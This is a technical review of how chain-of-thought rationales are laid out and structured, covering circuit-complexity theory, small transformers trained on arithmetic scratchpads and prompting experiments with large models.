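# The format and structure of chain-of-thought rationales generated by language models

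## What a rationale is and what forms it takes

A chain-of-thought rationale is the text in which a language model works towards an answer or justifies one. For example, a model asked how many apples a cafeteria has left can reply with only a number, or it can first write a rationale that states how many apples there were, how many the cooks used and how many they bought. A rationale can also take the form of Python code, the named fields of a JSON record (a plain-text data format that programs can read), a branching list of options, or thousands of words of trial and error. Around 2022, researchers showed that writing out the steps often raises accuracy a great deal. It is less settled how much the layout of the steps matters, apart from their content.

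### Why written steps can help

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To pick each token, the model runs the question and its own output so far once through a fixed stack of layers (a forward pass). It then adds the token to the text and runs again on the longer text.

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network with a fixed number of layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a longer question therefore makes each pass wider but not deeper, and that the model can only get more depth by writing a token and feeding it back in. A model that answers at once gets one pass, while one that writes 200 tokens first gets about 200 in sequence, each able to build on what the earlier ones wrote.

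Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had earlier given more practical reasons for having a model write out its steps in *Show Your Work*. The model can work longer on a harder problem, and it can write down an intermediate result and refer back to it. Having to choose a definite digit or word should also stop small numerical errors inside the network from building up. People can also read the steps to see where the model went wrong.

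The form of a step can matter because each step is input to the next. In long addition, if a line leaves out the carried 1, the model has to work out the carry again while adding the next column.

A model does not necessarily use the rationale it writes. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the written steps may be wrong and that later computation may ignore them. He et al. measured how much models depend on their rationales by altering finished ones on two mathematics benchmarks. Erasing the rationale lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy by as much, but shuffling whole sentences did not lower it. The models therefore needed the rationale's content but could find the answer with the sentences in any order. These experiments tested how models read a finished rationale, so they do not show whether a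 model could have written the same steps in a different order.

### From worked solutions to reasoning models

Researchers were collecting explanations for language tasks well before chain of thought. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) lists 65 datasets of them, in the form of highlighted passages, free text or structured explanations. This report uses "rationale" in a narrower sense, close to that of *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (Ling, Yogatama and colleagues, 2017). Ling and colleagues gathered about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with human-written solutions, which they called answer rationales. These mix ordinary language with algebra and derive the answer in small steps. Their model generated the rationale through a series of small instructions, such as copying a word or dividing two numbers, and only then chose an option. It got 36.4% right,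 while the standard networks they compared it with did no better than the 20% expected from guessing. The result was modest, since most of the problems it solved needed only one or two operations. More importantly, the model derived its answer from the rationale, whereas much earlier work had produced explanations after the fact.

Nye and colleagues trained transformers to write their intermediate work in a space called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the training text showed the addition column by column, with 9 + 7 giving 6 and a carried 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 giving 8. The models were trained on sums of up to eight digits. On sums of nine and ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while models with one improved steadily as they got larger. But when only 374 real programming tasks were available for training, models that wrote out a program's execution got 5% right, while models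 that predicted its output directly got 10% right.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) then replaced the training with eight demonstrations in the prompt, which are worked examples for the model to imitate. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from 18% to 57%. The gain appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more; smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps.

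Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the demonstrations too. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, then fed the model's response back in with a request for the final answer. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier arithmetic set. Prompts with eight demonstrations still scored higher, at 48.7% and 93.0%, and the added sentence did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions.

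A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well), to write a long rationale, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the full o1 model averages 74% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the reasoning trace, not the trace itself.

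Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers rewarded a model, R1-Zero, only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between required tags. During training, accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the word "wait" suddenly became more common as the model began to re-examine its earlier steps. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described training after the initial stage, together with extra computation at the time of use, as an increasingly important source of new capability.

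### Format and structure

The format of a rationale is its surface form, such as prose, code, JSON, tags or numbered steps. Its structure is how the steps are ordered and depend on one another, whatever the surface form. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinction. It treats each step as a node in a graph and each dependency as an edge, and separately classifies how a method represents that graph in text. The prompting methods it surveys include chains in prose, chains that mix prose and code, and a graph written as JSON.

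Even a rationale written in plain prose can have a complicated structure, because a sentence near the end may depend on two earlier results that are far apart and on nothing between them. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) recovers such dependencies by dividing a trace into steps and building a graph that shows where the reasoning moves forward, branches or merges.

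Confusing format with structure can make a comparison invalid. A request for JSON, for example, changes both if it also moves the answer to the top of the record. Format can also affect scores that are meant to measure reasoning ability. Nye and colleagues asked a model to trace small Python programs and end with the value of a variable named "output". The model tended to keep the program's own name for the variable, v0. Its accuracy was 26.5% when the researchers accepted v0, but would have been roughly zero under strict scoring.

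A model that writes its rationale as code can work through the program itself or hand it to a Python interpreter. If scores are higher with the interpreter, it may account for some of the improvement. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) therefore separates the trace from whatever executes it.

### How rationales differ

Rationales are written in anything from full sentences to bare symbols. *StyleBench* (2025) compares ordinary chain of thought with Chain-of-Draft, which asks for terse notes, and Sketch-of-Thought, which compresses the steps further into symbols suited to the task. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2023) divides a rationale into "bridging objects", such as the numbers and equations that carry the logic, and "language templates", the wording that connects those objects and supplies background knowledge.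 Terse styles mostly cut the language templates.

Steps have no natural size, and papers divide rationales into them differently. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) treats each sentence as a unit. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* first splits the text at blank lines, then adjusts the boundaries according to how each step begins. Besta and colleagues allow a step to be as large as a passage of text or a set of documents. At the small end, *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) notes that even setting one variable to zero can take several tokens. Any figure for the share of correct steps therefore depends on how the rationale was divided.

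A rationale can come before or after the answer. One that comes after can still explain the answer to a reader, but it cannot have helped produce it. When Wei and colleagues tried this order, most of the rationale's benefit disappeared.

More names for rationales refer to their shape than to any other feature. In a chain, each step follows from the one before. A scratchpad in the sense of Nye and colleagues is also a single line of work, but *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary chain of thought because it stores intermediate results for later steps to reuse. A tree, unlike either of these, keeps alternative partial solutions side by side, and a graph also lets separate branches join. According to *Reasoning Topology Matters* (2026), the computation needed for a chain is proportional to its depth *d*, while for a tree with *b* options at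 each step, it is proportional to *b* to the power *d*. Three options at each of five steps make 243 paths. A graph needs computation roughly proportional to its number of steps plus its number of connections, because branches can share results.

Length varies just as widely. Wei and colleagues' demonstrations are a few sentences long, whereas DeepSeek let R1-Zero write up to 65,536 tokens late in training. Long chains of thought add checking, backtracking and changes of approach to the direct sequence of steps found in short ones. The visualisation tool *ReTrace* (2025) divides DeepSeek-R1's long traces into four phases, beginning with a restatement of the problem and a first attempt at solving it.

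Finally, many rationales have markers at the start and end. Nye and colleagues put tags around the scratchpad, and many reasoning models put "think" tags around the trace, so that software can separate it from the answer.

The term "rationale" does not cover intermediate computation that never becomes readable text. For example, *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to use fixed blocks of special tokens as working memory instead of written steps.

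### One problem in five forms

A shop sells pens at £2 each or in packs of five for £7. A customer needs 12 pens. What is the least she can pay? In short prose, a rationale might run:

> Two packs give 10 pens for £14. The other 2 pens cost £4. 14 + 4 = 18, so the answer is £18.

A person can check every sum in seconds, but this is harder for a program because it must first work out what each number in the sentence refers to. The text also omits the reason for buying two packs rather than one or three.

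In Python:

```python
pens = 12
packs = pens // 5      # full packs: 2
singles = pens % 5     # left over: 2
print(packs * 7 + singles * 2)
```

If an interpreter runs this program, the arithmetic will be right, but the plan can still be wrong. The program buys as many full packs as it can without exceeding the number of pens needed, then buys the rest singly. This is the cheapest way to get 12 pens, but for 14 it would print 22, although three packs cost £21. Running the program for 12 pens would not reveal this flaw, because it finishes without errors and gives the correct answer.

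As JSON fields:

```json
{
  "packs": 2,
  "single_pens": 2,
  "cost_of_packs": 14,
  "cost_of_singles": 4,
  "answer": 18
}
```

Software can confirm that every field is present and redo the sums. But no field records the reason for the choice, so a reader cannot tell whether the model compared alternatives. The order of the fields also matters. If "answer" came first, the model would have to produce its answer before writing any of the sums, though the finished record would look just as tidy.

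As a tree of options:

```text
12 pens
  0 packs + 12 singles:          £24
  1 pack  +  7 singles: 7 + 14 = £21
  2 packs +  2 singles: 14 + 4 = £18  (cheapest)
  3 packs, 3 pens spare:         £21
```

This rationale is the first to address the word "least". It lists the options, so a reader can see which ones the model considered and whether any is missing. With three pack sizes and an order for 200 pens, the list would be too long to write or read.

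As a long trace:

> A pack works out at £1.40 a pen, so packs are cheaper. 12 / 5 is 2.4, so 3 packs, and 3 × 7 = 21. The answer is £21. Wait, that is 15 pens, and she only needs 12. With 2 packs she has 10 pens for £14, and 2 singles cost £4, so £18. What about 1 pack? 7 + 14 = 21, no better. All singles would be £24. So £18.

The reader can see the mistake, its correction, and why three packs are a bad buy. Checking this form takes more work than checking the short prose, because a reader has to read to the end to find the final answer, and an automatic scorer needs a rule for whether a step the model later retracted counts as an error.

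### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied these differences using several methods, each suited to different questions. They can prove what any transformer of a given kind can compute with or without written steps, but only under idealised assumptions and for tasks that mathematicians can characterise exactly. They can check such predictions by training small models from scratch. For exam problems such as those in the AIME, He and colleagues don't know the best possible score without a rationale, as they do for their algebraic test tasks.

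Testing whether a layout improves answers requires changing the layout while keeping everything else the same. Experiments with prompts, required output formats and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) try to do this, and their results are most reliable for the models and tasks tested. *Understanding LLM Failures* proposes a useful set of comparisons for a single question: a direct answer, the model's own rationale, a correct rationale substituted for it, a rationale with a small error, and irrelevant text of the same length.

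Scoring the steps of a rationale shows whether they are correct or consistent with one another, but not whether the rationale is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Large collections of traces show how models lay out their reasoning, but not why some layouts are associated with wrong answers. A model may backtrack more on harder problems, for example, which it is also more likely to get wrong. Studies of human readers can show whether people follow a rationale or catch its errors, though a layout that helps readers may not improve the model's accuracy.

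## Theory and small models trained from scratch

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so there are some tasks it cannot solve if it answers immediately. Theorists have worked out which tasks these are and how many written steps a transformer needs to solve them. Their results mostly concern the number of steps, not their layout. To study layout, researchers have trained small models from scratch on data they fully control.

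### What written steps make possible

Suppose five people sit in a row and swap seats, two at a time, a thousand times. A person could find the final seating by updating who sits where after each swap. Theorists like such tasks because each update depends on the one before.

To find out whether a transformer could answer such a question without written steps, theorists compare it with a circuit of simple logic gates. Each layer corresponds to a few levels of gates, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. With realistic limits on numerical precision, a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Multiplying two long numbers is in TC⁰. The seating problem almost certainly isn't,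 because it is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits can get deeper as the input grows. As of August 2026, however, nobody had proved that the two classes differ, or even that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how a transformer's expressive power changes when it can write some number of tokens before it answers. The table includes one later refinement.

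| Written steps for an input of *n* tokens | If *n* is 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Linear | About 1,000 | Any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one pass over the input, including the seating problem |
| Polynomial | 1,000,000, if the limit is *n*² | Exactly the problems in P |

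The refinement is in the logarithmic row, where Merrill and Sabharwal's own limit was slightly looser and Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, tightened it to TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal had in any case found no concrete reasoning problem for which so few steps would help. Their general result is:

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²)

Here CoT(*t*) is the set of problems that a transformer can solve with *t* written steps. TIME(*t*) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can solve in about *t* operations. The right-hand side ignores logarithmic factors. A transformer with *t* steps can therefore solve every problem that a Turing machine can solve in about *t* operations. If *t* is at least *n*, the transformer can solve only problems that a Turing machine can solve in roughly *t*² operations.

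The proof for linear steps follows the method a person would use for the seats. There are 120 possible seatings, so each can have its own token. At every step the transformer writes the current seating, uses attention to fetch the next swap from the list, and looks up the resulting seating. To imitate a full Turing machine, the transformer writes tokens that record what the machine wrote on its tape and which way it moved. It adds up the moves to find the machine's position, then searches for the last thing written there. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) has a similar result for circuits. With *T* steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of *T* gates can, even if the transformer's internal numbers have a fixed precision.

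Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied two tasks closer to school mathematics, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They used arithmetic modulo a prime so that every number fits in one token. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can solve either task at every problem size without writing intermediate steps. But a constant-width transformer with five layers can evaluate any expression if it rewrites the whole expression after each operation. In ordinary numbers, such a rationale would be (2 + 3) × 4 − 6 = 5 × 4 − 6 = 20 − 6 = 14. Four layers are enough for linear equations.

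Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers on these tasks and on two problems about sequences. Three-layer models trained on worked steps were almost always right, even on systems of five equations, whose solutions ran to about 500 tokens. Models trained on answers alone mostly scored below 60%, and adding layers did not bring them to the same accuracy.

### What the theorems leave open

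The limits on what transformers can do rest on few assumptions besides limited precision, meaning that each value inside the network is stored in a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. The limits therefore apply to large models as well as small ones. However, they concern inputs that can grow without bound and do not give the length at which a particular model will start to fail.

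The positive results assume more. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that attention spreads equally over the tokens it selects and ignores all others, that positions cannot attend to themselves, and that a normalisation step can act on part of a layer's input. Their proofs show only that suitable weights exist and, as they point out, training might not find them.

The theorems concern the number of steps, so they settle little about layout. A model could write each step as a single letter, a JSON record or a short sentence, and the length of the rationale would change only by a constant factor. He et al. prove limits on what a transformer can do without the content of its rationale, and these hold even if the rationale is unreadable or unfaithful. Their one result about structure is that if a rationale lifts accuracy above what any shallow circuit could reach, it must contain a chain of tokens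 that each depend on earlier ones, and this chain must get longer as the input does.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how short a rationale can be for idealised transformers whose attention heads each select a single token. According to the summary in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the input length for multiplication, finding a median, and parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s). Multiplication and parity are both in TC⁰, so the circuit results alone would allow some transformer to answer them without intermediate steps. Amiri and colleagues note, however, that transformers seem to need scratchpads for both in practice.

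### From what is possible to what a model can learn

Abbe and colleagues offer an explanation for this gap based on the globality degree, their term for the smallest number of input tokens that together give any usable clue to the answer beyond what the overall token counts reveal. For example, a model might have to say whether an odd number of the first ten bits in a long string are 1s. Knowing any nine of those bits still leaves both answers equally likely, so the degree is ten. If the model writes a running result after each bit, each result depends on only two tokens, the previous result and the next bit.

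They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently begin to learn a task only if this degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove this for one task about loops in a graph, under idealised training. In experiments on a similar task, the model had to decide whether two points lay on the same loop in a graph made of either one loop of 2*n* points or two loops of *n*. A model with 10 million parameters failed to learn this within 100,000 training iterations once *n* reached 7. When the training data traced the loop point by point, a transformer learned the task easily.

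Abbe and colleagues extended their proof to show that the barrier remains when a transformer can write a long scratchpad but gets no guidance on what to put in it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that outcome-based RL can lead a transformer to reason through a different graph task, but only with suitable training data. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve that task in one step, but a single-layer transformer can solve it by writing out its steps.

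### Adding in normal and reversed order

The order in which a model writes the digits of a sum has a similar effect, even with no rationale. To answer 358 + 467 = 825 in normal order, the model has to begin with the 8, which is 3 + 4 plus a carry from the tens. That carry can depend on the last digits of the question, since 358 + 441 is 799 but 358 + 442 is 800. A method that works for every sum of two three-digit numbers must therefore take all six digits into account before it writes anything. In reversed order the answer is 528, and the model can begin with the 5, which depends only on 8 + 7.

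| Digit written | Normal order (825) | Reversed order (528) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8, from 3 and 4, with a carry that can depend on 5, 6, 8 and 7 | 5, from 8 and 7 |
| Second | 2, from 5 and 6, with a carry from 8 and 7 | 2, from 5 and 6 and the last carry |
| Third | 5, from 8 and 7 | 8, from 3 and 4 and the last carry |

With the digits in reversed order, the model can recover each carry from the column it has just finished. For example, if it wrote 5 for the column 8 + 7, it must carry 1, because 8 + 7 is more than 5.

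Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, proved this difference between the two orders and tested it on a model with 10.6 million parameters. They trained the model from scratch on sums of up to three digits, using four layouts. Two of these were the normal and reversed answers, and the other two added a scratchpad. In the simplified scratchpad, the model writes each answer digit (A) and carry (C), then the answer:

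```text
A->5, C->1
A->2, C->1
A->8, C->0
825
```

The detailed scratchpad also copies the remaining digits and writes every small sum in full, such as 8 + 7 + 0 = 15.

| Layout | Training examples needed for 100% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal answer | Not reached: just over 85% with 10,000 |
| Reversed answer | More than 4,000 |
| Simplified scratchpad | 2,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | 1,000 |

The layouts cover the same arithmetic, so the differences come from how the text presents it. However, the detailed scratchpad does not necessarily require the least training text, since each of its examples is more than 200 characters long.

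Lee and colleagues also tested whether the trained models used the digits in this way. They replaced the first two answer digits with random wrong ones and had the model write the third. The normal-order model got the third digit exactly right 50% of the time and to within one 62% of the time. The reversed-order model got it exactly right 81% of the time and was never off by more than one, as one would expect if it adds the current column and takes only the carry from its earlier work.

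### Choosing the steps

An extra line in a scratchpad can make a large difference. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a small model learned to add four numbers. One layout grouped the digits by column and then gave the answer. For 123 + 214 + 321 + 132, it would look like this:

100(1 + 2 + 3 + 1) + 10(2 + 1 + 2 + 3) + 1(3 + 4 + 1 + 2) = 790

Another scratchpad also wrote out the column totals, here 100(7) + 10(8) + 1(10), before the answer. Training took about 60,000 iterations with no scratchpad, 10,000 with the grouped digits and 1,000 with the column totals.

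The steps that people find natural are not always the easiest for a model to learn. To compute 128 − 367, most people would notice that the second number is larger, work out 367 − 128 = 239 and add a minus sign. Lee and colleagues compared a scratchpad based on this familiar method with one that subtracts column by column, whichever number is larger, and ends with −300 + 61 = −239. The scratchpad based on the familiar method did considerably worse. In most of its errors, the model misjudged which number was larger but got the subtraction steps right. The comparison is a single step that may depend on many digits, whereas each column needs only two digits and a borrow.

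### Longer problems

Even with a good scratchpad, Lee and colleagues' models did poorly on numbers longer than those in their training data. But the layout affected the results of further training. When the researchers trained models that could add three-digit numbers on four-digit sums alone, the normal-order model lost its ability to add shorter numbers, while the model with the detailed scratchpad learned the longer sums and could still add the shorter numbers.

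Abbe and colleagues found that a model trained with an ordinary scratchpad can be limited to the number of steps in its training examples. They trained a model on graphs of 24 points in which the search always took 6 steps. It reached perfect accuracy on these but failed on graphs of the same size that needed 12. Their "inductive scratchpad" hardly changes the text, so a search written as "a>x>q>a" becomes "a#x#q#a". But when the model writes a new state, it has access only to the question and the latest state, as though each step were its first. It therefore learns one update that it can repeat. With this scratchpad, the model no longer failed on the 12-step graphs.

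With inductive scratchpads, models trained on the parity of up to 30 bits worked on 50 to 55 bits. Models trained on sums of up to 10 digits worked on 18, and another version extended from 4 digits to 26. This is good evidence that structure can matter more than format, since the text of the graph rationales is almost the same with and without the restriction. The arithmetic results are less clear evidence because they also required changes to the question, such as random spaces between the digits. In late 2026, *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) still called arithmetic on numbers longer than those in training an open challenge.

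### New combinations of familiar steps

A problem might also be of the usual length but combine familiar operations in a new way. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested models on such problems with DataAlchemy, a set of artificial tasks on strings of letters. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the rationale shows the string after the first operation.

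The models got the whole rationale and answer exactly right 100% of the time on combinations from the training data, but 0.01% of the time on a new combination of the same two operations. The researchers scored the steps and the answer separately and found two opposite kinds of failure. In the table, L is the letter change and M is the move.

| Combinations in training | Combination tested | Steps correct | Answer correct |
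|---|---|---|---|
| LL, LM, ML | MM | 100% | 0.01% |
| LM, ML, MM | LL | 100% | 0.01% |
| LM | ML | 0% | 100% |
| ML | LM | 0% | 100% |

The models seem to have used the nearest combination they had learned. If a model is asked to apply L twice to APPLE but follows the familiar LM instead, it will correctly write NCCYR, then answer CCYRN instead of APPLE. In the last two rows, the operations give the same result in either order, so a model can follow the wrong order and still reach the right answer.

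Zhao and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning can be a "mirage" that comes from patterns in the training data. Their results show that these models learned particular procedures rather than a general rule for combining operations, but training on only three combinations of two operations did little to favor such a rule. Correct steps followed by wrong answers are also less strange than they sound. There was only one string between question and answer, so the model simply got the first operation right and the second wrong.

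Further training in which about 0.015% of the data came from the new combination was generally enough to fix this failure quickly. Zhao and colleagues also prove that a model's expected error on new problems is at most the sum of its training error, a term that grows with the distance between the training problems and the new ones, and a small allowance for sampling. This bound guarantees good performance close to the training data but does not imply poor performance far from it.

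Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. The paper's "format" tests changed the query by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens, and insertions did the most harm. These tests did not compare different layouts of the rationale.

### Right answers with invalid rationales

DataAlchemy's rationales contain very few steps. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used longer rationales for artificial word problems, where a program can check every step. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. The training rationales were all valid and had no unnecessary steps. They then tested the model on harder problems, with 4,096 at each level of difficulty.

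A valid rationale must use the right quantities as well as the right numbers. In one problem, the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of salivary glands in each manatee are both 21. A rationale that adds the manatees instead of the glands gets the right total, but the checker rejects it.

| Operations | Accuracy | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
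| 15 | 98.8% | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 83.3% | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 58.0% | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) |

At 23 operations, nearly a third of the correct answers therefore came with an invalid rationale. These 750 rationales accounted for about 18% of all the problems at that level. The program could not parse 352 of them because they were malformed. Another 384 passed every check of grammar and arithmetic, and the program caught their errors only by comparing them with the problem. Doubling the length of training made no difference.

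Models are probably more likely to answer correctly by luck here than in ordinary arithmetic. The problems use arithmetic modulo 23, and multiplying by zero always gives zero, so a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. A model may also do useful computation even when its rationale is invalid. Puduppully and colleagues measured validity, not faithfulness, and models they trained on partly scrambled rationales answered about as well without ever writing a valid one.

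The training data also determined which steps the model included. Earlier researchers had seen models leave out irrelevant quantities and had taken this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on rationales that worked out every quantity, including irrelevant ones. On 15-operation problems, only 40% of its rationales were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. They then gave the original model familiar kinds of problems but asked about a different quantity. Among its correct answers to 20-operation problems, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. Nearly all the extra steps led towards the quantity in the original question, so the model was partly repeating its usual steps.

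### From small models to large ones

Small models may be poor stand-ins for large pretrained ones. A model trained from scratch on addition is trained on one task, usually in one layout, while a large language model is trained on many layouts of many tasks. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, whose training had already included a great deal of ordinary arithmetic, the reversed answer and the simplified scratchpad both did worse than the normal layout. In a pretrained model, an unfamiliar order can hurt more than its easier steps help. The ranking of layouts from small models therefore doesn't carry over directly to large ones, although the reason for it, that a step is easier when it depends on less, may still apply.

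Zhao and colleagues tried to answer the objection by varying the size of their models. The models trained from scratch behaved alike from 62,000 parameters to 3 billion, and two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, showed similar trends after fine-tuning on the letter tasks. This makes it unlikely that the failures are only a matter of size. But the researchers chose tasks on which the pretrained models had answered at random, so the experiment shows how a large model handles a narrow skill it has just learned, not how it combines skills it has practised in many forms. They also acknowledge that they cannot measure how far a question lies from a large model's training data when that data is not public.

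Variety in the training data may explain some of the difference. Feng and colleagues trained a model on expressions with 1 to 15 operators, and it still did well on 16 to 18. DataAlchemy's models were trained on a single length and failed when it changed by one letter. The tasks are too different to compare cleanly, but a large model's training data is much more like the varied case. Puduppully and colleagues also warn against extending their figures to the most capable models, whose rationales they say need to be tested directly.

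## Prompting experiments

A prompting experiment changes the text that a model receives but not its weights, which makes it an easy way to test large pretrained models. However, people outside the company that built a model rarely know which rationales were in its training data, so they may not be able to tell whether a demonstration that raises accuracy taught the model a method or only led it to use one it already had.

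### Which parts of a demonstration matter

Wei and colleagues changed the rationales in three ways to find out why their eight demonstrations worked. They tested each version on PaLM 540B and on LaMDA 137B, an earlier Google model.

In one version, the rationale was only an equation, such as 5 + 2 × 3 = 11 for a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. This hardly helped on GSM8K, whose questions are hard to turn directly into an equation, but it did help on problems with only one or two steps. Another version replaced each character of the equation with a dot. The dots gave the model extra forward passes but no intermediate results, and accuracy was about the same as without a rationale. Extra computation alone therefore did not explain the gain, at least in models that had probably never learned to use dots. Putting the rationale after the answer also removed most of its benefit,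 so activating relevant knowledge was not the main way it helped.

The wording of the rationales mattered less. Three of the researchers each wrote rationales for the same questions, one of them also wrote a terser set, and the team drew other demonstrations at random from GSM8K's training data. With LaMDA, every set beat demonstrations without rationales by a wide margin.

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) asked whether the steps in a rationale have to be correct. They distinguished bridging objects from the language templates that connect them. Bridging objects are numbers and equations in arithmetic problems, and people, places or other entities in factual questions.

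In one demonstration by Wang, Min and colleagues, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, and the question is how many are left after they eat 35. A valid rationale adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version calculates that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. This reasoning makes no sense, but it is still about Leah's chocolates, which the researchers called relevance, and each step still builds on the one before, which they called coherence. They removed the two properties separately in other versions.

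The experiments tested text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K questions and on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require combining several facts. The Bamboogle score, F1, gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one.

| Demonstrations | GSM8K accuracy | Bamboogle F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid rationale | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid reasoning, still relevant and in order | 39.5 | 39.4 |
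| Bridging objects out of order | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| Language templates out of order | 25.8 | 32.1 |
| Both out of order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Irrelevant bridging objects | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Irrelevant language templates | 32.8 | 29.4 |
| Both irrelevant | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Prompts with invalid reasoning kept about three-quarters of the gain that valid rationales gave over answers alone. When the model answered these prompts correctly, its own steps were almost always valid. When both parts of the rationales in the prompt were irrelevant, the model tended to write about something other than the question, such as cats and dogs. It did so in 15 of the 20 rationales that the researchers read.

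The comparison between validity and relevance is imperfect because the invalid demonstration about Leah ends with the correct answer, 39, while the one with irrelevant numbers ends with 21, which is wrong for the question above it. Even so, the results suggest that the demonstrations mostly showed the model what kind of text to write, and that it could already do the arithmetic. None of the changes had much effect on Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained on rationales for both kinds of task.

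Both sets of experiments used older models. In 2022, models usually needed a demonstration or an instruction to write a rationale, but later models often write one without being asked.

### When a problem outgrows its demonstration

If demonstrations mostly bring out abilities a model already has, they should be less useful for teaching it an unfamiliar procedure. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this with block stacking, a standard problem in planning research. The model gets a starting arrangement of blocks and a goal, and has to list moves that lead from one to the other. A program can check any plan, and adding blocks makes the problem harder.

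The researchers wrote demonstrations of methods that ranged from general to narrow. The most general labelled every action with the state before it, the reason it was allowed and the state after it, which would suit any planning problem. Another taught a method that solves every block-stacking problem by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the goal. A narrower stacking method assumed that all the blocks start on the table and belong in one stack. They tested all of these on 261 problems of that easy kind.

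| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Actions labelled with states | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Unstack everything, then rebuild | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Stack from the table | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that only the narrowest prompt came close to keeping the gain. Their figures only partly support this, since the general block-stacking method did nearly as well with two models and clearly better with Claude 3 Opus. The effect of problem size is stronger evidence for their view. The demonstrations showed stacks of two or three blocks, and accuracy fell sharply with every prompt as the goal grew towards 20 blocks, although the same procedure still worked and an ordinary planning program solved every problem.

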